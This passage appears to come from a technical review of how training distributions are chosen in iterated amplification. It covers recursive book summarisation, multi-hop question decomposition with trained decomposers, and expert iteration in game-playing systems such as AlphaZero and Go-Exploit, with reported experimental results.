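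First-subtree training scored higher than full-tree training on two automatic tests. BookSum compares a model's summaries with reference summaries. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words they share, first-subtree training scored 43.19 and full-tree training scored 41.51. NarrativeQA tests whether another model can answer questions about a book, here from the summaries alone. On ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences in the answers, first-subtree training scored 21.55 and full-tree training scored 21.03.

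These small leads for the first subtree probably mean little. On BookSum, its summaries averaged 806 tokens, compared with 719 for full-tree training and 1,167 for the references, so length alone could have raised the word overlap. On BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meaning, full-tree training was slightly ahead, and after a correction for length both scored 0.174. Both automatic tests used the joined summaries from one level below the root, so only the human ratings compare the root summaries.

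A model trained only on the openings of books and the two lowest levels of the tree could merge summaries two levels higher about as well as a model trained on those merges. This is good evidence that what a model learns from sub-questions can transfer to higher levels, though it would be stronger if training on the full tree had clearly gone well.

### Why the full tree disappointed

Training on the full tree did no better than training on the first subtree. It also got worse as it continued, and the final 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably weaker than the one before it. Before the final test, the researchers noticed this decline in ratings of individual tasks, and they used the earlier model for their other results. They offer several explanations, some of which fit the lack of improvement better than the decline.

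The sampling rule is a good explanation for the lack of improvement. Compared with the best first-subtree model, the best full-tree model was better at higher tasks and worse at lower ones, and its summaries of whole books were similar. We would expect this from moving practice away from the leaves, and worse leaf summaries affect everything built on them. But the rule is a poor explanation for the decline, because the final model had lower ratings at every height, including those with extra practice. Wu and colleagues suggest that the final model may have been better at composition but looked worse because it had worse leaf summaries to work from. That is possible, but the ratings they report aren't enough to confirm it.

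The noisy-label explanation has some direct support. Labellers agreed less often when they found the input summaries less coherent, and input quality falls towards the top of the tree. Moving up the tree too early therefore means training on less reliable judgements. This could well explain why the extra labels helped so little, but it doesn't obviously explain why a later model would do worse on leaves, whose input is the book itself.

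The researchers also did little tuning of the largest models' training settings, because of the cost. They could not rule out a bug in the code or chance differences between runs. Neither the imitation-trained model nor the reward model had become significantly worse on the lower tasks, so they suspected the reinforcement learning stage. The decline remains unexplained, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that training on high-level questions does harm.

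### Equal weight for each level

A more recent experiment came out in favour of weighting by depth. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model that hands parts of its task to copies of itself, and counted each level of the tree equally. With N attempts in a batch, N_d of them at depth d, and D as the greatest depth, each attempt at depth d gets the weight

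w_d = N / ((D + 1) · N_d).

On a synthetic task of crafting items from other items, with each copy rewarded for its own sub-task, the trained model succeeded 89% of the time with this weighting and 75% when all attempts counted equally. When every copy got the root's reward instead, the success rates were 79% and 61%.

The formula would give each leaf of the book tree in the table a weight of 0.28 and the root a weight of 56, so one root summary would count as much as 200 leaves. This is reasonable if the root's reward is reliable, as it was in the crafting task, where a program could check exactly whether each copy had succeeded. With books, it puts the most weight on the labels that people agree on least. The leaves also differ between the two tasks. A deep crafting task is a small, easy version of the one above it, and pooling all attempts spends most of the training on tasks the model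 soon learns to do. In the book tree, the model reads the book itself only at the leaves, so any detail it misses there is lost to the summaries above.

### How errors build up

Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. Part of the gap may also come from the raters, because those who judged whole-book summaries had read the book and could catch a false marriage proposal that nobody had noticed in the single tasks.

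A tree at least limits how often the model rewrites each fact. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) makes this argument against merging retrieved passages one after another. If each rewriting has a 2% chance of spoiling a given fact, 92% of facts survive the four summaries they go through in the book tree. If the model instead updated one running summary after each of 200 passages, a fact from the first passage would have less than a 2% chance of surviving.

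The error rate per step isn't fixed, however. In tests that mostly used chains of translations, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that less random word choice and tighter instructions reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. Training can reduce it much further. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to keep a running memory of 1,024 tokens while reading a long text in pieces of 5,000 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 80% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71% on texts of 3.5 million, which take about 700 memory updates. Without the reinforcement learning, the same procedure became substantially less accurate as texts grew longer. Unlike a book summariser, though, this model is given the question while it reads, so it only has to preserve a few facts.

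### Practising on its own summaries

Wu and colleagues asked whether generating the trees afresh during training would help. In their own reinforcement learning, a composition task used summaries that the current model had just written, but everything lower in the tree came from trees prepared in advance, sometimes by older models. Yu and colleagues generated every step afresh and gave each memory update the reward earned by the final answer, whereas no reward passed between nodes in Wu and colleagues' book summariser.

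*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train a model to update a summary as it reads. The model read scientific papers in up to 25 pieces and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. Another model then answered multiple-choice questions from that summary alone and lost points for wrong answers.

| Training | Claims supported by the paper | Supported claims per summary | Question score |
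|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 98.0% | 33.0 | 31.3% |
| Imitating prepared summaries | 75.0% | 21.0 | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for final answers only | 98.4% | 47.3 | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, with added rewards at each step (MaxIM) | 97.5% | 54.0 | 66.4% |

Jeong and colleagues attribute the 75% to a mismatch. The imitating model learned from good summaries written by another model but then had to build on its own summaries, and its errors compounded over 25 updates. However, the untrained model also built on its own summaries, and 98% of its claims were supported. Reinforcement learning therefore avoided damage done by imitation rather than repairing an existing weakness in accuracy, and it fitted more useful facts into the same space. Imitation may also have taught the model to state things it had no way of knowing, because the researchers prepared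 the training data with access to what the summaries would later be used for.

The comparison doesn't show whether fresh summaries or shared rewards caused the difference, because the reinforcement learning runs had both. It does suggest that rewards for single steps and a reward for the final result work best together. MaxIM's step rewards came from a fixed model that scored how well each summary predicted the answers and how closely it followed from the previous summary and the new text. Step rewards alone gave a question score of 50.3%.

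Fresh summaries can also move the mismatch to the reward model. Wu and colleagues expected that longer episodes would give the summariser more realistic inputs, but would give the reward model inputs less like those it was trained on. The results from Jeong and colleagues are consistent with this. Their question score was 57.1% when they kept the step rewards at full strength throughout training, and 66.4% when they phased them out around the middle and relied on rewards for final answers instead. There is no such automatic check for the final summary of a novel.

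### What a merge can't see

Some errors come from the splitting itself, and no change to the training mix would remove them. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates these errors from those a model makes because its input is too long. Wu and colleagues give the example of a slow build-up of love or resentment, hinted at in small details across many chapters. Each detail is too minor for its chapter's summary, so the theme never reaches the final summary, even if every summary is good.

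One remedy is to let composition tasks refer back to the book. Wu and colleagues liked this idea, but their models could read too little text at once, and it would have made the labellers' work harder. Models can now read far more at once, and researchers have often used the method by prompting, without any training. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 models to summarise novels and court documents of over 100,000 tokens. Adding passages from the source at each merge improved almost every measure of accuracy and quality. The best version overall kept the summaries and added key sentences from the original as evidence. Training a model this way should also soften the auto-induced shift, because part of each composition task's input would stay the same when the model is retrained.

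Another remedy is to state in the lower tasks what the result is for. In a small trial on NarrativeQA, Wu and colleagues added the question about the book to every task in the tree and asked for either an answer or a summary of the relevant information. They had not trained the model to do this. By their own judgement, the text at the root correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The drawback is that each new question requires another pass through the entire tree.

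## Sub-questions written to suit the model that answers them

In amplification, the designer trains the answering model on whatever sub-questions the splitting produces. The opposite approach keeps the answering model fixed and trains a separate *decomposer* to produce sub-questions that the answering model can already answer. The decomposer controls K, the table of which questions lead to which, so training it shifts the induced distribution towards questions that suit the answerer. The clearest examples come from *multi-hop question answering*, where a question requires several facts from different places, each counting as one *hop*.

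### A two-hop question from start to finish

Suppose someone asks how many children's books the writer of the sitcom *Maid Marian and her Merry Men* has written. One passage names the writer, and another counts his books. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, built a system called ModularQA that answers the question like this:

1. The decomposer reads the root question and writes "What writer was on Maid Marian and her Merry Men?"
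2. The answerer reads the passages and returns "Tony Robinson".
3. The decomposer reads the root question again, along with the first sub-question and its answer, and writes "How many children's books has Tony Robinson written?"
4. The answerer returns "sixteen".
5. The decomposer writes a marker meaning that it has no more questions, and the last answer becomes the answer to the root question.

The first sub-question is odd English, but its only purpose was to get the right name from the answerer, and it did. The answerer was a language model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about single passages, each answered by a phrase from the passage. ModularQA also had a calculator that could subtract numbers or dates, subtract a percentage from 100, and compare two values.

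### Learning what a model can answer

Nobody had written example decompositions for ModularQA, so Khot and colleagues worked backwards from answers to questions. They first trained a question writer on SQuAD to produce a question in SQuAD's style from a passage, an answer and some words to include. They then used simple rules to guess the intermediate answers for each root question. For a question like the one about Tony Robinson, the guess was the title of the second passage, if the first passage mentioned it. The question writer produced five candidates for each step, and they kept those for which the answerer gave the expected answer. They trained the decomposer on the remaining chains of questions.

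This method can produce sub-questions with words that aren't in the root question. One root question in DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic and comparisons, is how many years the services sector took to rebound. ModularQA generates one sub-question about when the sector rebounded and another about when it started "to take a dip", then sends the two resulting years to the calculator. A system that only cuts the root question into pieces could not produce the sub-question about the dip.

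The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale up to 100. On the DROP questions that ModularQA could handle, it scored 87.9, and a specialised system that didn't decompose them scored 91.6. ModularQA scored higher than that system when both had only a fifth of the training data (87.0 to 85.4) and on slightly altered questions (63.3 to 56.2). On HotpotQA, ModularQA scored 61.8, and a system that answered in a single step scored 75.5. Khot and colleagues suspect that the single-step system benefited from quirks of the dataset.

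Training the decomposer did not completely remove the mismatch. ModularQA normally tried several sub-questions at each step and searched for the best chain. When it had to use the most likely sub-question each time, its HotpotQA score fell from 61.8 to 42.4. The researchers explain that the answerer often can't answer the best sub-question, while another chain leads to the right answer. Much of the fitting therefore happened by trial and error while the system was in use.

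### Ten million simple questions

Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, fitted their decomposer to simple questions in general instead of to one answerer. They trained a classifier to recognise questions like those in SQuAD and HotpotQA, then ran it over web text. This increased their stock of simple questions from 130,000 to 10.1 million, and of hard ones from 90,000 to 2.4 million. For each hard question q, they looked for the two simple questions s₁ and s₂ with the highest value of

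sim(q, s₁) + sim(q, s₂) − sim(s₁, s₂),

where sim measures how similar two questions are. The last term discourages picking two versions of the same question.

These matches were rough and often concerned the wrong people or places, so the decomposer was trained to repair scrambled questions and to convert back and forth between hard questions and pairs of simple ones, rather than to copy the matches. Translation systems can learn in a similar way from texts in two languages that aren't translations of each other. An off-the-shelf model, never trained on multi-hop questions, answered the sub-questions. A third model took the root question, the sub-questions and their answers, and gave the final answer.

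The model with decompositions scored 80.1 F1 on HotpotQA, compared with 77.0 for the same kind of model without them. F1 rose from 65.2 to 76.2 on a version with deliberately misleading passages, and from 67.1 to 77.1 on one with a different selection of passages.

The gain came from the sentences found using the sub-questions. Adding the sub-questions without answers left F1 at 76.9, while adding the sentences that contained the answers, without the sub-questions, raised it to 80.2. *Complex Reading Comprehension Through Question Decomposition* (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2022) used sub-questions only as hints, and no model answered them. They improved F1 on hard DROP questions by 0.7 points when a model wrote them and 1.7 when people did. The paper's headline gain of 7.2 points also involved about nine times as much extra training data, which the baseline didn't get.

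Even a simple, well-formed sub-question can leave out information that was in the root question. One root question was whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson was older. The decomposer's sub-questions were who Annie Morton was and when Terry Richardson was born, and the answerer found a fashion model born in 1970 and a footballer born in 1999. The root question was more likely about the fashion photographer Terry Richardson, born in 1965, because it compared him with a model. If so, Richardson is older. The sub-question about him left out the comparison with Morton, which was the only clue to which Richardson was meant.

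### How the parts differ from the whole

Perez and colleagues used a classifier that could tell HotpotQA questions from SQuAD questions with 95.5% accuracy. The web questions it labelled as hard tended to be longer, with more conjunctions and comparison words such as "older". Their decomposer's two sub-questions had a combined length 1.08 times that of the root question, so each averaged just over half its length.

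In school mathematics, too, longer problems tend to be harder. In *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, the study in which easier problems had fewer sub-questions, ChatGPT made three attempts at decomposing each problem and answering the sub-questions. All three attempts succeeded on 54% of the problems, which averaged 218 characters, and all three failed on 18%, which averaged 269. One of the study's training methods kept only the decompositions that had led ChatGPT to the right final answer, so it also fitted the decomposer to a particular answerer.

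*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four-part questions. One asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that seven candidates can form. The playwright is Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, N is 35, and the party is Fine Gael. GPT-5.4, choosing from four options without writing out any reasoning, got 85–87% of the first three parts right, 66% of the last part, and 49% of the root questions. The researchers supplied the correct earlier answers with each part, so the last part was harder in itself.

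### Wrong parts under right answers

We would expect a model that answers a two-hop question correctly to know both parts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, checked this for three leading systems on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. These are the results when near-matches to the correct answer count as right:

| Result | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
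|---|---|---|---|
| Root right, both parts right | 36.3% | 47.4% | 40.9% |
| Root right, at least one part wrong | 34.8% | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| Root wrong, both parts right | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Root wrong, at least one part wrong | 24.7% | 19.0% | 28.6% |

The systems got at least one part wrong in between 38% and 49% of the root questions they answered correctly. One system correctly answered that Guns N' Roses promoted a certain Arnold Schwarzenegger film in 1999, but named the wrong film when asked which one it was. It could have found the year by looking near the band's name. Tang and colleagues think the systems had learned this kind of local matching instead of reasoning in two steps.

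The figure is much lower for a newer model on questions chosen to rule out such shortcuts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) dropped every question that the tested models could answer without all the necessary documents. When everything was in English, Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) got at least one part wrong in 12% of the two-hop questions it answered correctly. With the documents in other languages, it got the first part wrong in up to 33% of such questions. In most of these cases, the first document contributed more to the answer than usual. A model can evidently use a fact that it fails to state when asked, so a wrong answer to one part doesn't prove that it took a shortcut.

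Another check is to delete the evidence for one step. On the question sets in *REALHOP* (2026), which are designed so that every step matters, models then failed to find the answer in 89–98% of the cases they had previously got right.

### Right parts under wrong answers

The opposite failure occurs when a model gets each of two steps right separately but gets the combined question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the *compositionality gap* as the proportion of examples in which this happens. Press and colleagues described the gap in 2022 using GPT-3, and the 2025 paper found it in newer models too.

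The gap was small for the three systems of 2020, which were given the relevant passages. They failed on 8–10% of the root questions for which they could answer both parts. The gap is much larger when models must recall the facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on chains of facts it had already recalled correctly one by one. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two such facts correctly 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names, the models combined two of them correctly every time.

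On the four-part questions from Gu, Tong and colleagues, models that answered all four parts correctly got the root question right only about 60% of the time. Since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, they may have combined the parts in only about 47% of cases. Written reasoning added 21.9 points when the model answered all four parts correctly, and nothing when it got three wrong. Writing out the steps lets a model decompose the question itself, but it doesn't supply missing facts.

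Models are getting better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, tests this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Opus 4 reached 52% on a subset of better-known facts, so accuracy depends on how familiar the facts are as well as whether the model knows them.

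Even when a model answers most sub-questions correctly, its errors on them could account for much of its failure on whole problems. In *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a model given the correct earlier steps answered the next sub-question correctly 80–90% of the time. The paper concludes that failures on single steps explain few of the failures on whole problems. But a model that gets each of five steps right 85% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 44% of the time.

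### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trace the gap to a mismatch between training and use. They trained a small network on invented facts, presenting every fact on its own but only some of them in two-hop questions. The network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already appeared in two-hop training, but always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own. The first fact didn't need any two-hop practice.

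The order of a network's layers explains the asymmetry. For a single fact, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they never learned to do from single-fact training. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by using the same parameters for the lower and upper layers and running the input through them twice.

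Other experiments fit this account. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they almost always failed when one question combined the two steps if they hadn't practised such combinations for the people involved. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models couldn't combine two invented facts learned in later training, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This may be because real facts appear in many settings during a model's original training.

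A decomposer avoids the problem by sending a separate call for each fact, worded in the form the answerer was trained on. Meng and colleagues took the questions that Gemma had got wrong despite having both of the facts it needed, and gave it the sub-questions one at a time. Its average F1 on those questions rose from 7.2 to 39.8. A general instruction to think step by step helped less.

### Adapting the search as well

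Many current systems look up documents before they answer, so sub-questions also have to suit the search component, called the *retriever*. It turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passage whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Optimizing Question Semantic Space for Dynamic Retrieval-Augmented Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Q-DREAM, a system that adapts both the sub-questions and the retriever.

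One model splits the root question, and a second rewrites any sub-question that depends on an earlier one. For example, it turns "Who is the child of the director from #1#?" into a question that names the director, Anjan Choudhury. The researchers also grouped the training sub-questions into clusters with similar meanings and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters for the retriever, for each cluster. A new sub-question uses the adapter of the cluster it falls into.

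| Version | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Root question sent to the retriever whole | 37.2% |
| Split, without rewriting or adapters | 32.4% |
| Split and rewritten, without adapters | 44.4% |
| Split and rewritten, with adapters | 48.6% |

Splitting the question without rewriting the parts was worse than not splitting it, because a retriever can't find, for example, the child of an unnamed director. Supplying the missing context added 12 points, and the adapters added another 4.2. The number of clusters matters too. With too few, one adapter has to handle very different questions. With too many, similar questions fall into different clusters, and the adapters don't learn what those questions have in common.

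### What a fitted decomposer can't ask

ModularQA could handle only 18.7% of DROP's training questions. On HotpotQA, 65% of its errors involved sub-questions whose answers were yes, no or a list. The model that answered the sub-questions could return only a single phrase, so the system had no good way to ask whether someone was a musician or to ask for every touchdown a player scored.

Adding another answerer would widen the range, but yes-or-no sub-questions also weaken the method used to create the training data. Few irrelevant questions will produce an expected name by accident, but many will produce an expected "yes". Khot and colleagues point out that checking for a "yes" therefore doesn't separate useful sub-questions from useless ones.

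A closely fitted decomposer also has to be refitted when the answerer changes. Perez and colleagues noted that using final accuracy to decide when to stop training their decomposer would take a lot of computation and tie it to a particular question-answering model. They instead checked how well the root question could be reconstructed from its sub-questions, with little loss of accuracy. With this looser fit, replacing an answerer that scored 66.7 on HotpotQA by itself with one that scored 56.3 lowered the full system's score only from 80.1 to 79.9. In iterated amplification, the answerer changes throughout training, so a decomposer fitted as closely as ModularQA's would have to be refitted repeatedly.

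Fitting the decomposer to the answerer doesn't teach the answerer anything new. However good the decomposer becomes, the system can solve a root question only if some chain of sub-questions leads to it that the answerer can already answer. Training the answerer on the sub-questions, as Christiano and colleagues did, can extend the range of questions it can answer, but the designer then has to make sure that the training distribution covers them. The form of the sub-questions is less restricted with general-purpose language models, which can answer yes-or-no questions and return lists. Specialised components such as retrievers still do badly with questions unlike those they were trained on, so it is still worth adapting questions to suit them.

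## Expert iteration and the positions a game player trains on

A program that learns a board game by playing against itself also trains on sub-questions. The root question is what to play in the opening position, and each sub-question is what to play in a later position. Researchers have varied the mix of training positions many times and measured the strength of the resulting players, a comparison that the amplification experiments lacked.

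*Expert iteration* pairs a slow *expert*, which looks ahead to find a good move, with a fast *apprentice*, a neural network that learns to pick that move without looking ahead. The search is a form of amplification, and the imitation is distillation. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board with stones. One round has four steps:

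1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supply positions.
2. In each sampled position, the expert runs 10,000 simulated continuations, concentrating on the moves that look best, and records how often it tried each move. This procedure is *Monte Carlo tree search*.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict those proportions.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches.

With a trained apprentice suggesting moves, as in step 4, the search won 97% of games against the same search without an apprentice. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

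AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, runs a similar loop. Its network gives a probability for each move and a *value*, an estimate of the game's result. AlphaZero searches before every move of its training games, whereas the apprentice in Hex played its own games quickly and the expert only labelled positions from them. When a game ends, AlphaZero stores each position with the proportions from the search and the game's final result as training targets.

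### Positions played and positions only searched

The search examines hundreds or thousands of positions to choose one move, which takes the game to a single new position. K, the table of which questions lead to which, therefore has two versions. One links each position only to the next position in the game, and the other links it to every position the search examines. AlphaZero trains on the distribution of positions reached in play, but its targets depend on value estimates for the positions in the search. With 200 simulations per move, the network evaluates up to 200 new positions for each one added to the training data.

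This breaks the coverage condition from iterated amplification, so the network has to generalise to positions that appear only in search. Many of these are a few moves away from a position in some training game, which should help. When the search reaches the end of a game, the rules also give the correct result. But *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) points out that AlphaZero explores late positions poorly, because it always starts from the opening and picks moves at random only near the beginning. After that, it plays the move it searched most.

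There are also fewer independent value targets than positions, because all the positions in a game share one result. A game of 60 moves gives 60 separate search targets but only one result. Anthony and colleagues avoided this overlap by taking only one position from each game, which also gave every game equal weight. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained on all positions and so gave long games more weight. It used about 100,000 times as much computation in training, so getting the most from each position mattered less.

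### The expert's positions or the learner's own

A learner that sees only an expert's games never learns what to do after its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert such a learner can do. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the positions the expert reaches. The learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

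The square comes from the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of ε over T steps then means a probability of Tε of going wrong on that step. After that, the learner may spend the whole task in situations it wasn't trained on and incur the full loss at all T steps, which gives an expected total of T × Tε. Ross and colleagues note that errors do grow this fast on some problems.

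Their remedy is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each position the learner reached, and these labels join all the earlier data. The learner then retrains on everything, and the process repeats. Its mistakes change the positions it meets, which is an auto-induced distributional shift, and the new labels follow that shift. The extra cost is now at most

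u × T × ε,

plus a remainder that shrinks with more rounds. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the collected positions, and u is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1. For a task of 60 steps and an error of 0.1%, the two bounds then allow 3.6 and 0.06 extra mistakes.

The linear bound has several conditions:

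- The expert must be available to label whatever positions the learner reaches.
- Mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong step can ruin all the rest, u is about T and the square returns.
- The training method must do nearly as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The proof gets this from an assumption about the shape of the loss that neural networks generally don't satisfy.
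- The guarantee applies to the best policy from any round, which need not be the last.

The problem is milder in games scored only by winning and losing. The learner departs from the expert's play at some point in the game with probability at most Tε, and the worst result is that a win becomes a loss, so even training on the expert's positions gives a bound linear in T. DAgger still helps when single mistakes do little harm. For example, if no wrong move lowers the chance of winning by more than 0.1, DAgger's bound is ten times smaller.

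Error doesn't have to grow with the square of the task's length in other tasks either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners that train to give the expert's moves high probability, instead of minimising the number of wrong moves. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same position, the paper bounds the difference between the learner's and the expert's whole runs. The bound depends on the number of demonstrations and the number of policies the learner could choose from, with no separate factor for the length of the task. It can shrink to zero only if one of those policies matches the expert. An apprentice that answers in one step probably can't match a search of 10,000 simulations everywhere, so the result is less reassuring for expert iteration.

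In Hex, Anthony and colleagues began with 100,000 positions from games played by a weaker search, then added three batches of 100,000 from games played by the latest apprentice. The apprentice gained 120 Elo, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of its games against the earlier version. It also won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. The researchers did not train a comparison network on 300,000 more positions from the original source, so part of the gain may come from having four times as much data.

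The same experiments show that networks with similar average error rates can differ in strength. A network trained on the expert's single chosen move mispredicted that move 47.0% of the time, and one trained on the search proportions mispredicted it 47.7% of the time, yet the second was about 50 Elo stronger. Training on the proportions penalises a wrong choice between two similar moves only lightly, so the network can become more accurate on the choices that matter more.

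### Practising from one distribution, judged from another

DAgger changes the training positions by letting the learner play from the usual start. A designer who can place the learner in any position can instead choose where it starts in practice. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) analyses this option. Let D be the true starting distribution, as in the paper, and let μ be the *restart distribution*, which the designer chooses for practice. The learner trains from μ but is judged on how well it plays from D.

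Suppose training continues until no change of policy would improve the learner's choices by more than ε on average, over the positions it reaches from μ. Kakade and Langford prove that its shortfall from optimal performance, starting from D, is at most

ε / (1 − γ)² × max over s of [ d*(s) / μ(s) ].

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the task. The function d*(s) is the share of time that an optimal player starting from D spends in position s, with later steps discounted. The last factor, the *mismatch coefficient*, is the largest ratio, over all positions, of how often an optimal player visits a position to how often practice covers it. The N in the earlier bound on root error is an upper limit on a similar ratio, D0(q) / D1(q).

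One of their examples shows why a broad μ can help. It has 50 positions in a row with a reward at the right-hand end, and two of the three available actions lead left. A learner that starts at the left and acts at random needs over 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from. If practice starts equally often in each of the 50 positions, some runs begin next to the reward, and the mismatch coefficient is at most 50.

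In a large game, μ should be broad but not uniform. Sensible play never reaches most legal Go positions, so a uniform μ would give the important ones almost no weight and make the coefficient enormous. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page that traces such results, lists their result as requiring "an oracle to the optimal state distribution". In imitation learning, the expert's demonstrations can partly substitute for this oracle. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes methods that restart the learner in positions from those demonstrations, so that it doesn't have to search every path from the true start.

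A perfect player would be best from every start, but a learner of limited capacity trained on a broad μ may do well on average from μ and badly from D. Kakade and Langford therefore suggest mixing some of D into the practice distribution. They show that this changes the final guarantee only slightly, but they don't prove that performance from D will improve at every update.

### Self-play from archived positions

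Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, changes only where AlphaZero's training games start. Some games start from the opening position, and the rest from a position drawn at random from an archive. They tried archives of positions reached in play and archives of positions that appeared in the search, whether or not they were also reached in play. Some archives kept only the most recent positions, while others kept every position or a sample from all of training.

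They trained 30 copies of each of the four versions and had them play 30 copies of ordinary AlphaZero. On a 9×9 Go board, the four versions won 75–80% of games a third of the way through training and 64–67% at the end. In Connect Four, they won 59–64% at the end. Versions that used archives of searched positions learned faster in Connect Four, but in Go, versions that used positions from play did at least as well. Closing the gap between played and searched positions is therefore not always the most useful change.

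AlphaZero predicted results less accurately than Go-Exploit even in games from the opening, the only start it had trained on. Its average squared error in Go was 0.293, compared with 0.214–0.241 for the Go-Exploit versions. This suggests that practice on later positions transfers to complete games. However, each program predicted the results of its own games, and some programs' games may have been easier to predict.

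Games that start from mid-game positions are also shorter, so Go-Exploit finished at least 147 games per training step in Go, compared with 75 for AlphaZero. This gave it about twice as many independent results to learn from. The experiments don't separate the effect of these extra results from that of the wider range of positions.

KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, varies its training games in a milder way. It samples the first few moves from the network's probabilities, without search, and occasionally goes back to try a different move. When Trudeau and Bowling added this to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it helped slightly, but much less than the archive did.

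Random draws from an archive become less useful as the player improves, because it already handles most of the positions. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead restarted games from positions that the program had misjudged. They define the *regret* of a position as

R(s_t) = average of (V_i − z)² from move t to the end of the game,

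where V_i is the search's value for the move it chose and z is the actual result. An extra part of the network learned to rank positions by regret, including positions that appeared only in the search. Half of the training games started from a small store of high-regret positions, and the other half from the empty board.

The resulting players were on average 77 Elo stronger than AlphaZero and 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex. By this measure, Go-Exploit had lost its early lead over AlphaZero by the end of training, though it still did better than AlphaZero against other programs in all three games. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, so small differences may be due to chance.

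Continuing to train a Go network that was already strong gave a more striking result. The network had won 69.3% of games against a KataGo network of the same size. Further training from high-regret positions raised this to 78.2%, while the same amount of ordinary AlphaZero training gave 70.2% and Go-Exploit gave 69.2%. In the main Go runs, the average regret of a stored position fell from 0.655 when it entered the store to 0.296 when it left. Some of that fall would have happened without learning, because a position can enter the store after one unlucky game.

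Researchers have begun to restart language models from partly finished reasoning in a similar way. A model's answers become less varied during reinforcement learning, so it stops reaching some intermediate steps that earlier versions reached. In *Thinking Seeds*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave the current model the beginning of an answer by an earlier version and let it write the rest. The model scored 52.19 on code generation when they trained it only on the new part, 50.20 when they also trained it on the old beginning, and 48.58 with ordinary training. An old intermediate step can therefore be a useful starting point even when training the model to reproduce it lowers the score.

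The choice of restart point also matters. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) trains models to repair their own partial solutions to Sudoku puzzles and mazes. It selects the partial solutions on which a few more steps make progress, and reports that this selection improves accuracy. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sends a model back to an earlier step in its current reasoning and has it retry the next step. Since the same model wrote the earlier steps, the restart doesn't introduce unfamiliar text.

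### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Strong Go programs have failed badly in positions that are rare in their own games. One example is problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, which many players consider the hardest Go problem ever composed. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's development on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, earlier programs almost completely failed on it.

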